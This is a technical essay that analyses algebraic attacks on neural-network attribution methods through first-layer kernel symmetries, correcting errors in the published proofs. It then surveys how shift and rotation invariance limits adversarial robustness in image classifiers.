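An attribution method scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. The simplest one uses the gradient ∇F(x) as the list of scores. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by the difference between the two points:

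IG(x) = (x − x′) ⊙ ḡ, where ḡ = ∫₀¹ ∇F(x′ + s(x − x′)) ds

and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so each one is a feature's share of the difference in output.

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on attribution methods. Their attack used optimisation to search for a nearby input with the same predicted label but different attribution scores. Dombrowski and colleagues later optimised inputs towards a chosen false explanation, and linked this vulnerability to the curvature of the network's output. Where the output curves sharply, the gradient changes over short distances, and so do explanations that depend on it.

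Simpson and colleagues wanted a method that would also show where the altered input comes from. They call x̃ an adversarial attack on an explanation method φ, a network F and an input x if it meets three conditions:

1. ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, so the change is within the budget.
2. F(x̃) = F(x), so the output is the same.
3. φ(F, x̃) ≠ φ(F, x), so the explanation is different.

The attack is algebraic if x̃ = gx for an element g of some group acting on the inputs. When that group is a symmetry group of F, the second condition holds automatically and no optimisation is needed. The second condition is stricter than the usual one because every output score has to stay the same, not just the label. The third condition is very weak because any difference in the explanation satisfies it, however small, and the new explanation doesn't have to be wrong.

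### The symmetry group of the first layer

We can write the network as F(x) = f(Wx + b), where W is a matrix with n columns, b is a fixed vector and f is all the later layers. Any transformation of x that leaves Wx + b unchanged for every x also leaves F unchanged, whatever f is, and there are two kinds of such transformation.

- Shifts by a vector u in the kernel of W, because W(x + u) = Wx.
- Invertible matrices g with Wg = W, because W(gx) = Wx. Simpson and colleagues call the group of these matrices P_W.

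The matrices g in P_W and the shifts u in ker(W) together give the maps x ↦ gx + u, which form the group P_W ⋉ ker(W). The symbol ⋉ denotes a semidirect product, in which the matrices act on the shifts when the maps are composed. Applying (g, u) and then (h, v) takes x to hgx + (hu + v), and hu is still in the kernel because Whu = Wu = 0.

For example, the network F(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on three inputs has W = (1, 1, 0). The kernel of W consists of all vectors (−a, a, c), so it has two dimensions. P_W contains the matrix that swaps x₁ and x₂, and any matrix that rescales x₃ by a non-zero factor and leaves x₁ and x₂ unchanged.

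To find the generators of P_W, suppose that W exp(tA) = W for every t. Differentiating at t = 0 gives WA = 0. Conversely, if WA = 0, every term of W exp(tA) after the first vanishes and only W remains. The Lie algebra is therefore the set of matrices whose columns all lie in ker(W). It is spanned by matrices of the form A = uzᵀ, with u in the kernel and z arbitrary. If z is perpendicular to u, then A² = 0 and the exponential series stops early:

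exp(tA)x = x + t(z · x)u.

Simpson and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a different Lie algebra, the matrices A with Aw = 0 for every row w of W, which doesn't match the action the paper uses. This algebra is correct for their 2024 paper, where g acts on the network by F(gᵀx), but the 2025 paper drops the transpose from the action without changing the algebra. For example, with W = (1, 1, 0), the matrix A with first row (1, −1, 0) and zeros elsewhere satisfies their condition, yet exp(A) takes (1, 0, 0) to (e, 0, 0), which raises the output from 1 to about 2.72. The correct condition for the 2025 action is Aᵀw = 0.

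### Keeping the change within the budget

A symmetry may move an input a long way, so the attacker needs to know how large t can be. Subtracting the identity from the exponential series and bounding each term gives

‖exp(tA) − I‖ ≤ e^(|t|‖A‖) − 1,

where ‖A‖ is the operator norm, the most that A can stretch any vector. For the ℓ∞ norm this is the largest sum of absolute values in a row of A. Multiplying by ‖x‖ bounds the distance that x moves, and solving for t gives the result of Simpson and colleagues: exp(tA)x is within ε of x whenever

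|t| ≤ (1/‖A‖) · ln(1 + ε/‖x‖).

In the example with u = (−1, 1, 0) and z = (0, 0, 1), A has operator norm 1. For x = (2, 1, 5), exp(tA)x = (2 − 5t, 1 + 5t, 5). When ε = 1.5, the formula gives the bound t ≤ ln 1.3, or about 0.26. The true limit is 0.3, so the bound is valid and only slightly conservative here.

None of this machinery is necessary for attacking a single input, however. For any g in P_W,

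W(gx − x) = Wgx − Wx = 0,

so gx − x always lies in ker(W). Each matrix moves a given input by some kernel vector, and the attacker could have added that vector directly. The orbit of x under the whole group is just x + ker(W). For a network with 784 inputs and a first layer of rank 16, P_W has 784 × 768 = 602,112 dimensions, but each orbit has only 768. An attacker can pick any kernel vector, rescale it to length ε and add it to the input, which is the second of the two algorithms in the 2025 paper.

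### The effect on integrated gradients

This observation also makes it possible to calculate the effect of the attack exactly. Let u be in ker(W) and keep the baseline x′ fixed. Since F(z + u) = F(z) for every z, the gradients at z + u and z are equal as well. Moving the endpoint from x to x + u shifts each point on the path by a multiple of u, so every gradient along the path stays the same and so does their average ḡ. Only the factor in front changes:

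IG(x + u) = (x + u − x′) ⊙ ḡ = IG(x) + u ⊙ ḡ.

The score of feature i therefore changes by exactly uᵢḡᵢ. These changes add up to u · ḡ, which is zero because every gradient of F is perpendicular to the kernel, so the attack shifts scores between features without changing their total.

In the example, let x = (2, 1, 5) with a zero baseline and u = (−1.5, 1.5, 0). The gradient is (1, 1, 0) along the whole path.

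| | Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1, 5) | 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| After | (0.5, 2.5, 5) | 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 2.5, 0) |

The first feature's share of the output falls from two thirds to one sixth, and the second feature becomes the most important. The new scores are still correct, because at the new input x₁ contributes 0.5 to the output and x₂ contributes 2.5. Whether this deceives someone reading the explanation depends on whether they would notice that the input had changed.

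The function in this example is also linear around both inputs, so the curvature that Dombrowski and colleagues identified plays no part. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* says that explanations are vulnerable fundamentally because the network itself is vulnerable. Kernel shifts are an exception, because they work on any network whose first layer discards information, including one whose predictions are very hard to change.

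The formula also shows when the attack fails. If u = (0, 0, 1), the input becomes (2, 1, 6) but the scores stay at (2, 1, 0), because the only feature that changed has zero gradient. This happens for every baseline, so Simpson and colleagues' 2024 claim that kernel shifts attack integrated gradients for any baseline is too strong. The 2025 version adds an assumption that the exceptions have measure zero, but that measure covers arbitrary directions in input space as well as baselines. Users look at individual features, which are only a few of those directions and may all be exceptions, as they are here. If the first layer has dense weights, though, most kernel vectors will change at least some scores.

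The 2024 paper also contains an error in the other direction. It says that distance-preserving symmetries in P_W fail as attacks when the baseline is zero. But swapping x₁ and x₂ is such a symmetry, and it changes the scores from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0).

This swap shows how weak the third condition is. When the two features traded places, their scores did too, as they should in a faithful explanation. By the same standard, rotating a photograph would count as an attack on the explanation of a rotation-invariant classifier if the budget allowed it, because the map of important pixels rotates too. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, offer a better test, which requires explanations of an invariant network to agree with its symmetries. They measure how nearly an explanation stays fixed, or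 changes in the matching way, when a symmetry acts on the input. Integrated gradients passes their equivariance test exactly on the swap, even though the swap meets all three conditions for a successful attack.

### SmoothGrad and LIME do not change

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over d noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ ∇F(x + aᵢ),

where the aᵢ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Theorem 5.11 of the 2025 paper states that every element of P_W ⋉ ker(W), apart from the identity, gives an attack on SmoothGrad. In fact none of them does. Each element moves x by some kernel vector u, and ∇F(x + u + aᵢ) = ∇F(x + aᵢ) for every noise vector. With the same noise, the explanation is identical. With fresh noise, it differs only as much as two runs on the original input would. The plain gradient is the case without noise, and it doesn't change either.

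The paper's own Proposition 5.10 already implies that a kernel shift can't change the SmoothGrad score. Under that proposition, the score stays the same if the same transformation acts on the network, the input, the noise and the direction in which the score is measured. Of these, a kernel shift changes only the input. The proof of Theorem 5.11 refers back to the argument for integrated gradients, but that argument depends on moving the input while the baseline stays fixed, and SmoothGrad has no baseline.

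Theorem 5.13 extends the claim to LIME, which perturbs the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs and reports that model's coefficients. Simpson and colleagues rely on a result by Agarwal and colleagues that C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, is equivalent to SmoothGrad. Any attack on one would then also work on the other, but this symmetry group provides no attack on either, because C-LIME fits its linear model to values of F(x + aᵢ), which a kernel shift does not change.

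The original LIME is different because it switches off parts of the input. In the example, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1 before the attack, but only from 3 to 2.5 after it. SHAP, another common method, replaces features with reference values in various combinations and averages the effects. With zero as the reference, its scores in this example match those of integrated gradients both before and after the attack. So a kernel shift can affect methods that compare the input with a fixed reference, but not methods that use only F's behavior around the input.

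The 2025 paper also gives a bound of εL√n on the change in SmoothGrad, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F, the most the output can change per unit of distance. The true change for these symmetries is zero. For other transformations the bound can fail, because its proof wrongly assumes that L also limits how fast the gradient changes. The function |x| has L = 1, but moving from −0.01 to 0.01 flips its gradient from −1 to 1. If the noise is very small, SmoothGrad changes by nearly 2, about a hundred times the bound of 0.02.

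Simpson and colleagues also extend their result to neuron conductance, which measures how much of the integrated-gradients total passes through a hidden unit. Shifting the input along ker(W) doesn't change any hidden unit's value anywhere on the path, so it can't change any conductance. They instead apply their theorem to the later part of the network, where the shift acts on the hidden values. An attacker who controls only the input would need an input that produces those shifted values, which may not exist. For instance, no input can produce a negative value after a ReLU.

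### A rotation that is not a symmetry

Besides shifts, the 2025 paper gives a recipe for rotations that are supposed to leave the output unchanged. Proposition 4.5 takes a vector y in ker(W) and any other vector x, forms the matrix

Â = ½(xyᵀ − yxᵀ),

and states that exp(Â) belongs to P_W and preserves distances. The second part is true, because Âᵀ = −Â and the exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation. The first part requires WÂ = 0. Since Wy = 0,

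WÂ = ½(Wx)yᵀ,

which is zero only if Wx = 0 or y = 0. Both vectors have to be in the kernel, while the proposition asks this only of y.

With W = (1, 1, 0), y = (1, −1, 0) and x = (1, 1, 0), Â generates rotations in the plane of the first two inputs, and exp(Â) rotates that plane by one radian. This rotation takes (1, 0, 0) to about (0.54, 0.84, 0), so the output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) rises from 1 to about 1.38.

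The paper's algorithm for "multiplicative" adversarial examples repeats the mistake by pairing kernel vectors with the input. This would work for an input with Wx = 0, but the first layer wouldn't respond to such an input. For x = (2, 1, 5), y = (1, −1, 0) and ε = 0.5, the algorithm returns a point within the budget whose output is about 3.02 instead of 3. The difference is small because t is small, but it violates the second condition, which exact symmetry was supposed to guarantee. If both vectors are in the kernel, exp(Â) rotates the kernel within itself and leaves everything perpendicular to it in place, as intended.

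### The experiments

The experiments Simpson and colleagues describe use shifts, so the error in the rotations doesn't affect them. The researchers trained a two-layer network on each of three data sets and attacked integrated gradients and SHAP. Each network had fewer first-layer units than inputs, so a kernel was certain to exist.

| Data | Inputs | First-layer units | Smallest possible kernel dimension | Test accuracy |
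|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 784 | 16 | 768 | 96.06% |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 30 | 16 | 14 | 96.81% |
| Network traffic from phones | 20 | 8 | 12 | 97.27% |

For MNIST, they started with an image of a 5 and built a kernel vector meant to look like a 3, using the 3's pixel values as coefficients for a set of basis vectors of the kernel. The result looks like a 3 only if each basis vector is concentrated near the right pixel. Projecting the 3 onto the kernel would be more dependable, because it gives the kernel vector closest to the 3. They added the vector they had built to the 5 in increasing amounts. The output stayed the same, but the integrated-gradients explanation moved further from the original as the perturbation grew.

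The perturbation budget for MNIST was ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 32 times the common budget of 8/255. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so this budget is large enough to turn any image into any other, and the first condition excludes only invalid pixel values.

The formula for integrated gradients shows why a small budget would have achieved much less. With a black baseline, a white pixel has a score of ḡᵢ, and a kernel shift of at most 8/255 changes it by at most 3%. Black pixels start with a score of zero and can each gain up to 3% of ḡᵢ. If a digit consists of 150 white pixels on a black background and ḡ has the same magnitude everywhere, the 634 background pixels together could gain at most 13% as much score as the digit's pixels started with. That might make the background faintly visible in the map of important pixels, but it wouldn't turn the explanation of a 5 into one for a 3.

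The 2025 paper's own bound on the change in integrated gradients is (2‖x − x′‖₂ + ε√n)L. The first term doesn't contain ε, so the bound stays large even when the perturbation is tiny, although the paper's conclusion describes the possible change as limited by a multiple of ε. By the exact formula, a kernel shift changes any single feature's score by at most εL. For an MNIST image at distance 9 from the baseline and ε = 8/255, the paper's bound is about 600 times larger.

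The perturbed image must also have valid pixel values. Adding a kernel vector that subtracts from a black pixel makes that pixel negative, and clipping it to zero takes the perturbation out of the kernel. An attacker could avoid this by solving for a vector u with Wu = 0 that also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Many such vectors should exist in 768 dimensions, but rescaling an arbitrary kernel vector won't produce one.

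In the breast cancer data, the features are statistics of cell samples. The attack on a malignant case gave high scores to mean radius, mean perimeter, mean texture and worst area, which had been unimportant in the original explanation. Simpson and colleagues don't give the size of this perturbation. The features depend on one another, since the perimeter of a roughly round cell is nearly proportional to its radius. A kernel shift need not preserve such relations, so it could easily produce measurements that no real sample has. For the traffic data, where the network distinguished Android from iOS, the perturbation had size 1, but that figure means little without the scale of the features.

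Each of these results illustrates the attack on one input. Simpson and colleagues don't report how often the attack succeeds at a given budget, or compare it with ordinary perturbations of the same size or with the optimisation methods of Ghorbani and Dombrowski. They leave the choice of a suitable ε for each data set to future work. The experiments confirm the algebraic prediction that kernel shifts change integrated gradients and SHAP without changing the output, but they don't establish that inconspicuous shifts can change these attributions much.

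### What the kernel implies about the robust radius

Kernel symmetries constrain the gradient far more than image rotations and shifts do. Rotations and shifts constrain it in at most three directions, while the kernel of the MNIST network constrains it in at least 768 of 784. Adversarial perturbations can therefore change that network's predictions only through the remaining directions, of which there are at most 16.

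Any perturbation δ is the sum of a part in the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The kernel part has no effect on the output, and removing it can only shorten δ in the ℓ2 norm, so the shortest perturbation that changes the label is perpendicular to the kernel. An attacker looking for such a perturbation and a defender trying to prove that none exists can therefore both restrict the search to 16 dimensions.

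An attacker can still benefit from the kernel part when δ is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose W = (2, 1) and the label changes once Wδ reaches 3. The shortest δ that changes the label in the ℓ2 norm is (1.2, 0.6), whose largest entry is 1.2. Adding the kernel vector (−0.2, 0.4) gives (1, 1), which has the same effect on the network but a largest entry of 1.

We can't determine the length of the shortest perturbation from the kernel, just as we couldn't determine it from the rotation invariance of sin(K‖x‖). Replacing W by 100W leaves the kernel unchanged, but the new network gives the same output at x as the old one gave at 100x.

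The kernel is more useful for checking whether a network ignores directions that carry no useful information, such as a pixel that is black in every training image. An attacker can't use that pixel if W maps its direction to zero. Otherwise, the network has leftover weights of the kind that Melamed and colleagues studied.

### When the first layer discards nothing

If W has rank n, it maps only the zero vector to zero, so the first layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different values of Wx. Simpson and colleagues (2024) prove that P_W then contains only the identity. The kernel provides no shifts either, so the method finds no nontrivial symmetries.

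A fully connected layer with fewer units than inputs always has a nontrivial kernel, which is why the experiments used 16 units for 784 pixels. Convolutional layers usually have far more outputs than inputs. For a 32×32 colour image with 3,072 values, a layer with 64 filters that keeps the image's width and height produces 65,536 numbers. If the filters are 3×3, each patch contains 27 values, and the layer computes 64 weighted sums of them. Unless the filters are unusually redundant, those sums determine the patch. Every pixel belongs to some patch, so the sums together determine the whole image and the kernel is trivial.

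A layer with more outputs than inputs can still have a kernel. If the weights of every filter add up to zero within each colour channel, as in a set of pure edge detectors, brightening the whole image by a constant amount leaves the layer's output unchanged, except near the image's borders. Some other architectures compress their input in the first layer. A vision transformer, for example, cuts an image into patches and multiplies each by the same matrix. If the matrix maps 16×16 colour patches, which have 768 values, to 384 numbers, the kernel has at least 384 dimensions per patch. Simpson and colleagues tested neither a convolutional network nor a transformer, although their theory covers convolutional layers that have a kernel.

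An injective layer may still nearly discard a direction. If Wu is very short compared with u, adding u to the input barely changes the layer's output, so the label may stay the same. A singular value decomposition of W finds such directions and orders them by how much W shrinks them. They are only approximate symmetries, so the attacker would have to recheck the prediction after every shift, and the exact formula for integrated gradients would become an approximation.

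A trivial kernel also doesn't mean that the network has no symmetries, because later layers can create them. Take a single input x and two hidden units, with

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and is injective, but F is invariant to changing the sign of x. Changing the sign swaps the two hidden values, and the second layer's output does not depend on their order.

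Group-equivariant convolutional networks also get their invariance from a later step, the final pooling. The condition Wg = W requires the first layer's output to stay the same, so it misses the symmetry the designers built in. Finding such symmetries requires knowing the later layers or estimating the symmetries from experiments on the network's behaviour.

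## When added invariance lowers robustness

Invariance limits how robust a classifier can be, because some transformed copy of an input may lie closer to another class than the original does. This limit does no harm if the correct answer is the same along every orbit and the classifier has to handle every transformed copy anyway. But invariance can reduce accuracy or robustness if the correct answer changes along an orbit or the transformed copies never occur in use. Trained networks are often far less robust than the limit allows, so their robustness also depends on how they achieve invariance.

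### The orbit-distance limit

Suppose a group acts on the inputs and preserves distances, and an invariant classifier gives x and y different labels. Let D be the orbit distance between them, the smallest value of ‖x − gy‖ over all g in the group, and choose a g that reaches it. By invariance, gy has the same label as y, so x and gy have different labels and lie D apart. Their midpoint is D/2 from each, and its label must differ from at least one of theirs. One of the two therefore has a robust radius of at most D/2. Since the radius at gy equals the radius at y,

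min(r(x), r(y)) ≤ D/2,

where r is the robust radius. This holds in any norm that the action preserves.

A classifier can attain the limit by giving each input z the label of whichever orbit is closer. It is invariant because moving z along its own orbit changes neither distance. If z is less than D/2 from x, then by the triangle inequality, it is more than D/2 from every copy of y, so it gets x's label. The same argument applies around y.

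For a classifier that needn't be invariant, the midpoint argument gives a limit of ‖x − y‖/2 instead, which is never smaller than D/2 and can be much larger. For example, under quarter turns of the plane, x = (2, 0) and y = (0, 1) are about 2.24 apart, but a quarter turn takes y to (1, 0), which is only 1 from x. Requiring invariance therefore lowers the limit from about 1.12 to 0.5.

That drop is a real loss only if the classifier never needs to label the rotated copies. Suppose it must label them, and some classifier, invariant or not, labels every point of both orbits correctly with a robust radius of at least r. Balls of radius r around points of different orbits can't overlap, so the distance D between the orbits is at least 2r. The nearest-orbit classifier then also has a robust radius of at least r at all these points. Invariance that matches the task therefore doesn't reduce the attainable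 robustness. The same argument applies to whole classes if each orbit is replaced by the union of all orbits in a class. Some certificates also use orbit distance to measure the size of the perturbation an attacker is allowed.

### The digits 6 and 9

In many typefaces a 9 is a 6 turned by 180 degrees, so the orbit distance between them is zero, and a classifier that is invariant to half turns must give both the same label. This is excessive invariance in the sense of Jacobsen and colleagues, and no training method can remove it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same failure occurs when a model is made robust beyond the distance at which the true label changes.

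*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) restates a general theorem that an invariant classifier's error rate is at least the total probability of inputs whose correct label differs from the most common label on their orbit. For example, if all ten digits are equally frequent and 6 and 9 share their orbits, the classifier must get one of the two wrong, so its error rate is at least 10%.

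*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) tests this on printed digits with a network that is invariant to quarter turns and reflections. The network did slightly better than the bound allows, probably because in some fonts a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6. It did better still on handwritten 6s and 9s, which differ more, but remained worse than an ordinary convolutional network. It also lost accuracy on 2 and 5, which look similar after a flip, and on 4 and 7, which look similar after a quarter turn and then a flip.

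With handwritten digits, invariance to half turns therefore leads to a small margin rather than a guaranteed error. Suppose a 6 and a 9 are 10 apart in the ℓ2 norm, but only 3 apart when the 9 is turned upside down. An ordinary classifier could have a robust radius of 5 at both digits, but one that is invariant to half turns has a radius of at most 1.5 at one of them.

### Shift-invariant linear classifiers

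Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, study wrap-around shifts, starting with linear classifiers. Their theorem concerns the constant or "DC" component of a signal with d entries,

m(x) = (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d,

which is its mean brightness multiplied by √d. If a linear classifier has to label every shift of every training input correctly, it can do so only if all the DC components of one class lie below all those of the other. The largest possible gap between the classes is then the gap between their DC components.

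The proof is an averaging argument. Let w be the classifier's unit-length weight vector. Averaged over all shifts of x, the score w · x equals m(w)m(x), because the shifted copies average to a flat image. The lowest score among the shifts of one input is at most its average, and the highest among the shifts of another is at least its average. The gap between the two is therefore at most m(w) times the difference in DC components. Since w has length 1, m(w) is at most 1, with equality only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights also give every shift of an input the same score, so the gap then equals the bound.

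The limit in this proof applies to any linear classifier that gets all the shifts right, even if its weights aren't invariant, though the invariant one does best. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2023) shows that, for two-class problems, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps takes a linear equivariant network to the invariant classifier with the largest margin. Training on transformed copies of the data leads to the same classifier. So for linear classifiers, the loss of robustness comes from having to handle every shift, and building the symmetry into the architecture doesn't add to it.

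### A bright dot and a dark dot

Singla and colleagues' main example uses two images that are grey (value 0) except at the same pixel, which is 1 in one image and −1 in the other. The images are 2 apart, so an unrestricted linear classifier can put its boundary at distance 1 from each. Singla and colleagues call the full gap of 2 the margin. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the images' DC components, which are 1/√d and −1/√d for images with d pixels, so its boundary is only 1/√d from each. For a 28×28 image, this is 1/28, or about 0.036.

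The orbit-distance limit is much higher. Shifting the dark dot to another pixel reduces the distance between the images from 2 to √2, so an invariant classifier can have a robust radius of up to √2/2, or about 0.71. A classifier reaches this limit if it adds the values of the brightest and darkest pixels and answers "bright" when the sum is positive. To change its answer for the bright dot, an attacker has to lower the dot's pixel to some value a and darken another pixel to −a. The smallest such perturbation has a = ½ and length √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71.

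| Rule for a 28×28 image | Shift-invariant | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the dot's own pixel | no | 1 | 1 |
| Sign of brightest plus darkest pixel | yes | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Sign of the sum of all pixels | yes | 0.036 | 0.0013 |

In the ℓ2 norm, invariance reduces the radius by 0.29 and linearity reduces it by a further 0.67. The gap between the linear and nonlinear radii widens with image size. At 224×224, the linear radius falls to 0.0045, while the nonlinear radius is still 0.71.

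Singla and colleagues explain why a neural network might nevertheless learn the linear rule. They use a standard result that a very wide network, trained on squared error, predicts with a weighted sum of similarities k(z, xᵢ) between a new input z and the training inputs. With two training images x and −x, the prediction is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). For a two-layer fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, this difference is exactly 2z · x, which gives a radius of 1 at the dot. A convolutional network with global average pooling averages the similarities over all pairs of patches. The difference is then proportional to the sum of z's pixels times the sum of x's pixels, so the prediction depends on z only through its mean brightness.

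The proof requires a two-layer network with infinite width and no biases, and exactly two training images that are negatives of each other. This last condition makes the ReLU's nonlinearity cancel, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Averaging the cubes of the pixel values is also shift-invariant and has an ℓ2 radius of 0.71, so average pooling does not by itself cause the fragility. As the theory predicts, attacks on real, finite networks needed a perturbation of length close to 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the convolutional one.

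### Shift invariance in trained networks

Singla and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs with real data. They measured consistency, the percentage of cases in which a random shift leaves the predicted label unchanged, and attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, fully connected networks matched shift-invariant convolutional networks in clean accuracy but were more robust, especially against larger perturbations.

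In the best-controlled comparison, the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. The comparison used one architecture on MNIST, with 1,000 filters as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Wrap-around padding lets the filters slide, which adds shift invariance without adding weights. Consistency under shifts was 18% with no padding, 30% with 16 pixels of padding, 71% with 24 and 98% with 28.

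On larger data sets, the networks being compared differ in much more than their invariance. AlexNet, an early convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, had a consistency of 35% on CIFAR-10, compared with over 75% for ResNets, a later and deeper design. AlexNet had lower clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew. On ImageNet, two vision transformers with consistencies of 78% and 84% were more robust than two ResNets with 87% and 88%. Because the whole architecture differs, a gap of a few points in consistency is a weak explanation for the difference in robustness.

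A synthetic experiment shows more clearly when invariance lowers robustness. Each class contained n signals with 2,000 entries each. The first data set used random orthogonal vectors. The second used sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. For n = 50, the average ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example was as follows.

| Data | Fully connected | Shift-invariant |
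|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

On the waves, the shift-invariant network was twice as robust as the fully connected one, and with 200 signals per class it was three times as robust. Shifting a wave only mixes the sine and cosine of its own frequency, so the shifted wave stays perpendicular to the other class and gets no closer to it. Every wave also has mean zero, so by Singla and colleagues' theorem no shift-invariant linear classifier could separate the two classes. The network must have used a fairly robust nonlinear rule.

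The random vectors are harder to explain. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that shifts shrink the margin by adding dimensions to the data. In a test on fully connected networks, a larger guaranteed margin improved robustness, and the number of dimensions mattered little once the margin was large. But random vectors in 2,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and so are their shifts. If they have length 1, the orbit-distance limit is roughly 0.67, compared with 0.71 without shifts. Both networks fell far below these limits, so the limits can't account for the drop from 0.113 to 0.033, which must come from the boundaries the networks learned.

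### Rotation robustness and norm-bounded robustness

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, argue that accuracy on randomly rotated or shifted images trades off against robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. They support this with a theorem about a statistical model and with experiments on ordinary CNNs and G-CNNs.

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features. The feature x₀ equals y with probability p, where p is at least ½, and −y otherwise. Each other feature xₜ is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean 2cₜy/√d, where c is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. Each of these features predicts y only weakly, but together they predict it correctly about 97% of the time. A "rotation" shifts the weak features in a cycle and leaves x₀ in place, just as rotating an image leaves its centre in place. Kamath and colleagues choose c from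 an error-correcting code, so that its rotated versions differ from it in many positions. When p is close to ½, even the best classifier for unrotated inputs is at most 85% accurate on rotated ones.

The attacker may change each feature by up to 4/√d, which is enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature. If s is the accuracy on randomly rotated inputs, the theorem bounds the accuracy under attack by

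1 − s(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.6, a classifier that is 90% accurate on rotated inputs can be at most 40% accurate under attack.

However, the theorem concerns accuracy on rotated inputs, which is different from invariance. The classifier that outputs x₀ ignores everything that rotates, so it is exactly invariant. Its accuracy is p on original and rotated inputs, and also under attack if d is above 16. The same bound applies to ordinary accuracy, which accuracy under attack can't exceed, so no classifier in this model does better than p under attack. The most robust classifier is therefore fully rotation-invariant. Using the weak features to become more accurate is what lowers robustness in the model, and the proof applies an earlier trade-off between accuracy and robustness, by Tsipras and colleagues, to the rotated inputs.

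According to the paper's *Supplementary Material*, this budget is large enough for an attacker to imitate the rotation by changing the average pattern of an unrotated input into that of a rotated one. Accuracy on rotated inputs then can't be lower than accuracy under attack, so in this model robustness to attack guarantees some robustness to rotation. Real images are different, because a quarter turn changes many pixels by far more than 8/255.

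Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by random angles of up to θ in either direction, and raised θ from 0 to 180 degrees. As θ grew, the networks became more invariant and less robust. For an ordinary CNN on MNIST, accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.3 fell from about 65% to 20%, and the estimated average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to below 4. G-CNNs showed the same trend. However, the G-CNN for MNIST ended in ordinary fully connected layers and had no final pooling over orientations, so it had to learn its invariance from rotated images. Its result therefore doesn't directly test exact built-in invariance.

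Conversely, adversarial training with larger perturbation budgets made networks more robust to PGD, but random rotations and shifts changed their predictions more often. The table gives results for VGG16, an ordinary CNN, on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and rotations of up to 180 degrees. The last column is the accuracy under PGD divided by the accuracy on upright images.

| Training | Upright | Rotated | Under PGD | PGD ÷ upright |
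|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Ordinary, rotated images | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% | 56% |
| Adversarial, rotated images | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% | 60% |
| Rotated images, then CuSP | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% | 56% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points and accuracy on upright images by 25. Among the images a network classified correctly, the share still classified correctly under attack rose slightly, from 56% to 60%. For a ResNet, it rose from 57% to 58%. At this budget, the rotation-trained networks were less accurate but no more fragile on the images they got right. One plausible reason for the lower accuracy is that a network of the same size had a harder task to learn. The MNIST results are stronger evidence of added fragility, because boundary distances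 shrank there too.

Training a network for adversarial robustness and rotation invariance one after the other doesn't work. When Kamath and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and trained it on rotated images, its accuracy under PGD attack dropped to 0%. When they reversed the order, accuracy on rotated images fell back to 33%.

The proposed remedy, CuSP, is a training curriculum that rotates images at random and then perturbs them adversarially. Each time the learning rate drops, the range of rotations and the perturbation budget ε both increase, for example from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. Starting from a network already trained on rotated images, CuSP was more accurate than plain adversarial training with rotated images, by 4 points under PGD, 9 points on unattacked rotated images and 12 points on unattacked upright ones. Most of the gain on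 unattacked images came from raising ε gradually. Accuracy on upright images was already 62% when training used the full range of rotations from the start and only ε increased.

CuSP gives a better compromise but doesn't remove the conflict. It remains 8 points below the best purely adversarial training under PGD and about 20 points below ordinary training on rotated images. Kamath and colleagues found that PGD with 100 steps gave nearly the same results as with 10, but they didn't use AutoAttack.

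### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent parallel to Singla and colleagues' account comes from quantum machine learning. In *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman (2026) analyse a classifier that samples an image's pixels along concentric rings, so a rotation shifts the values around each ring. They excluded the digit 9 from MNIST because it resembles a rotated 6.

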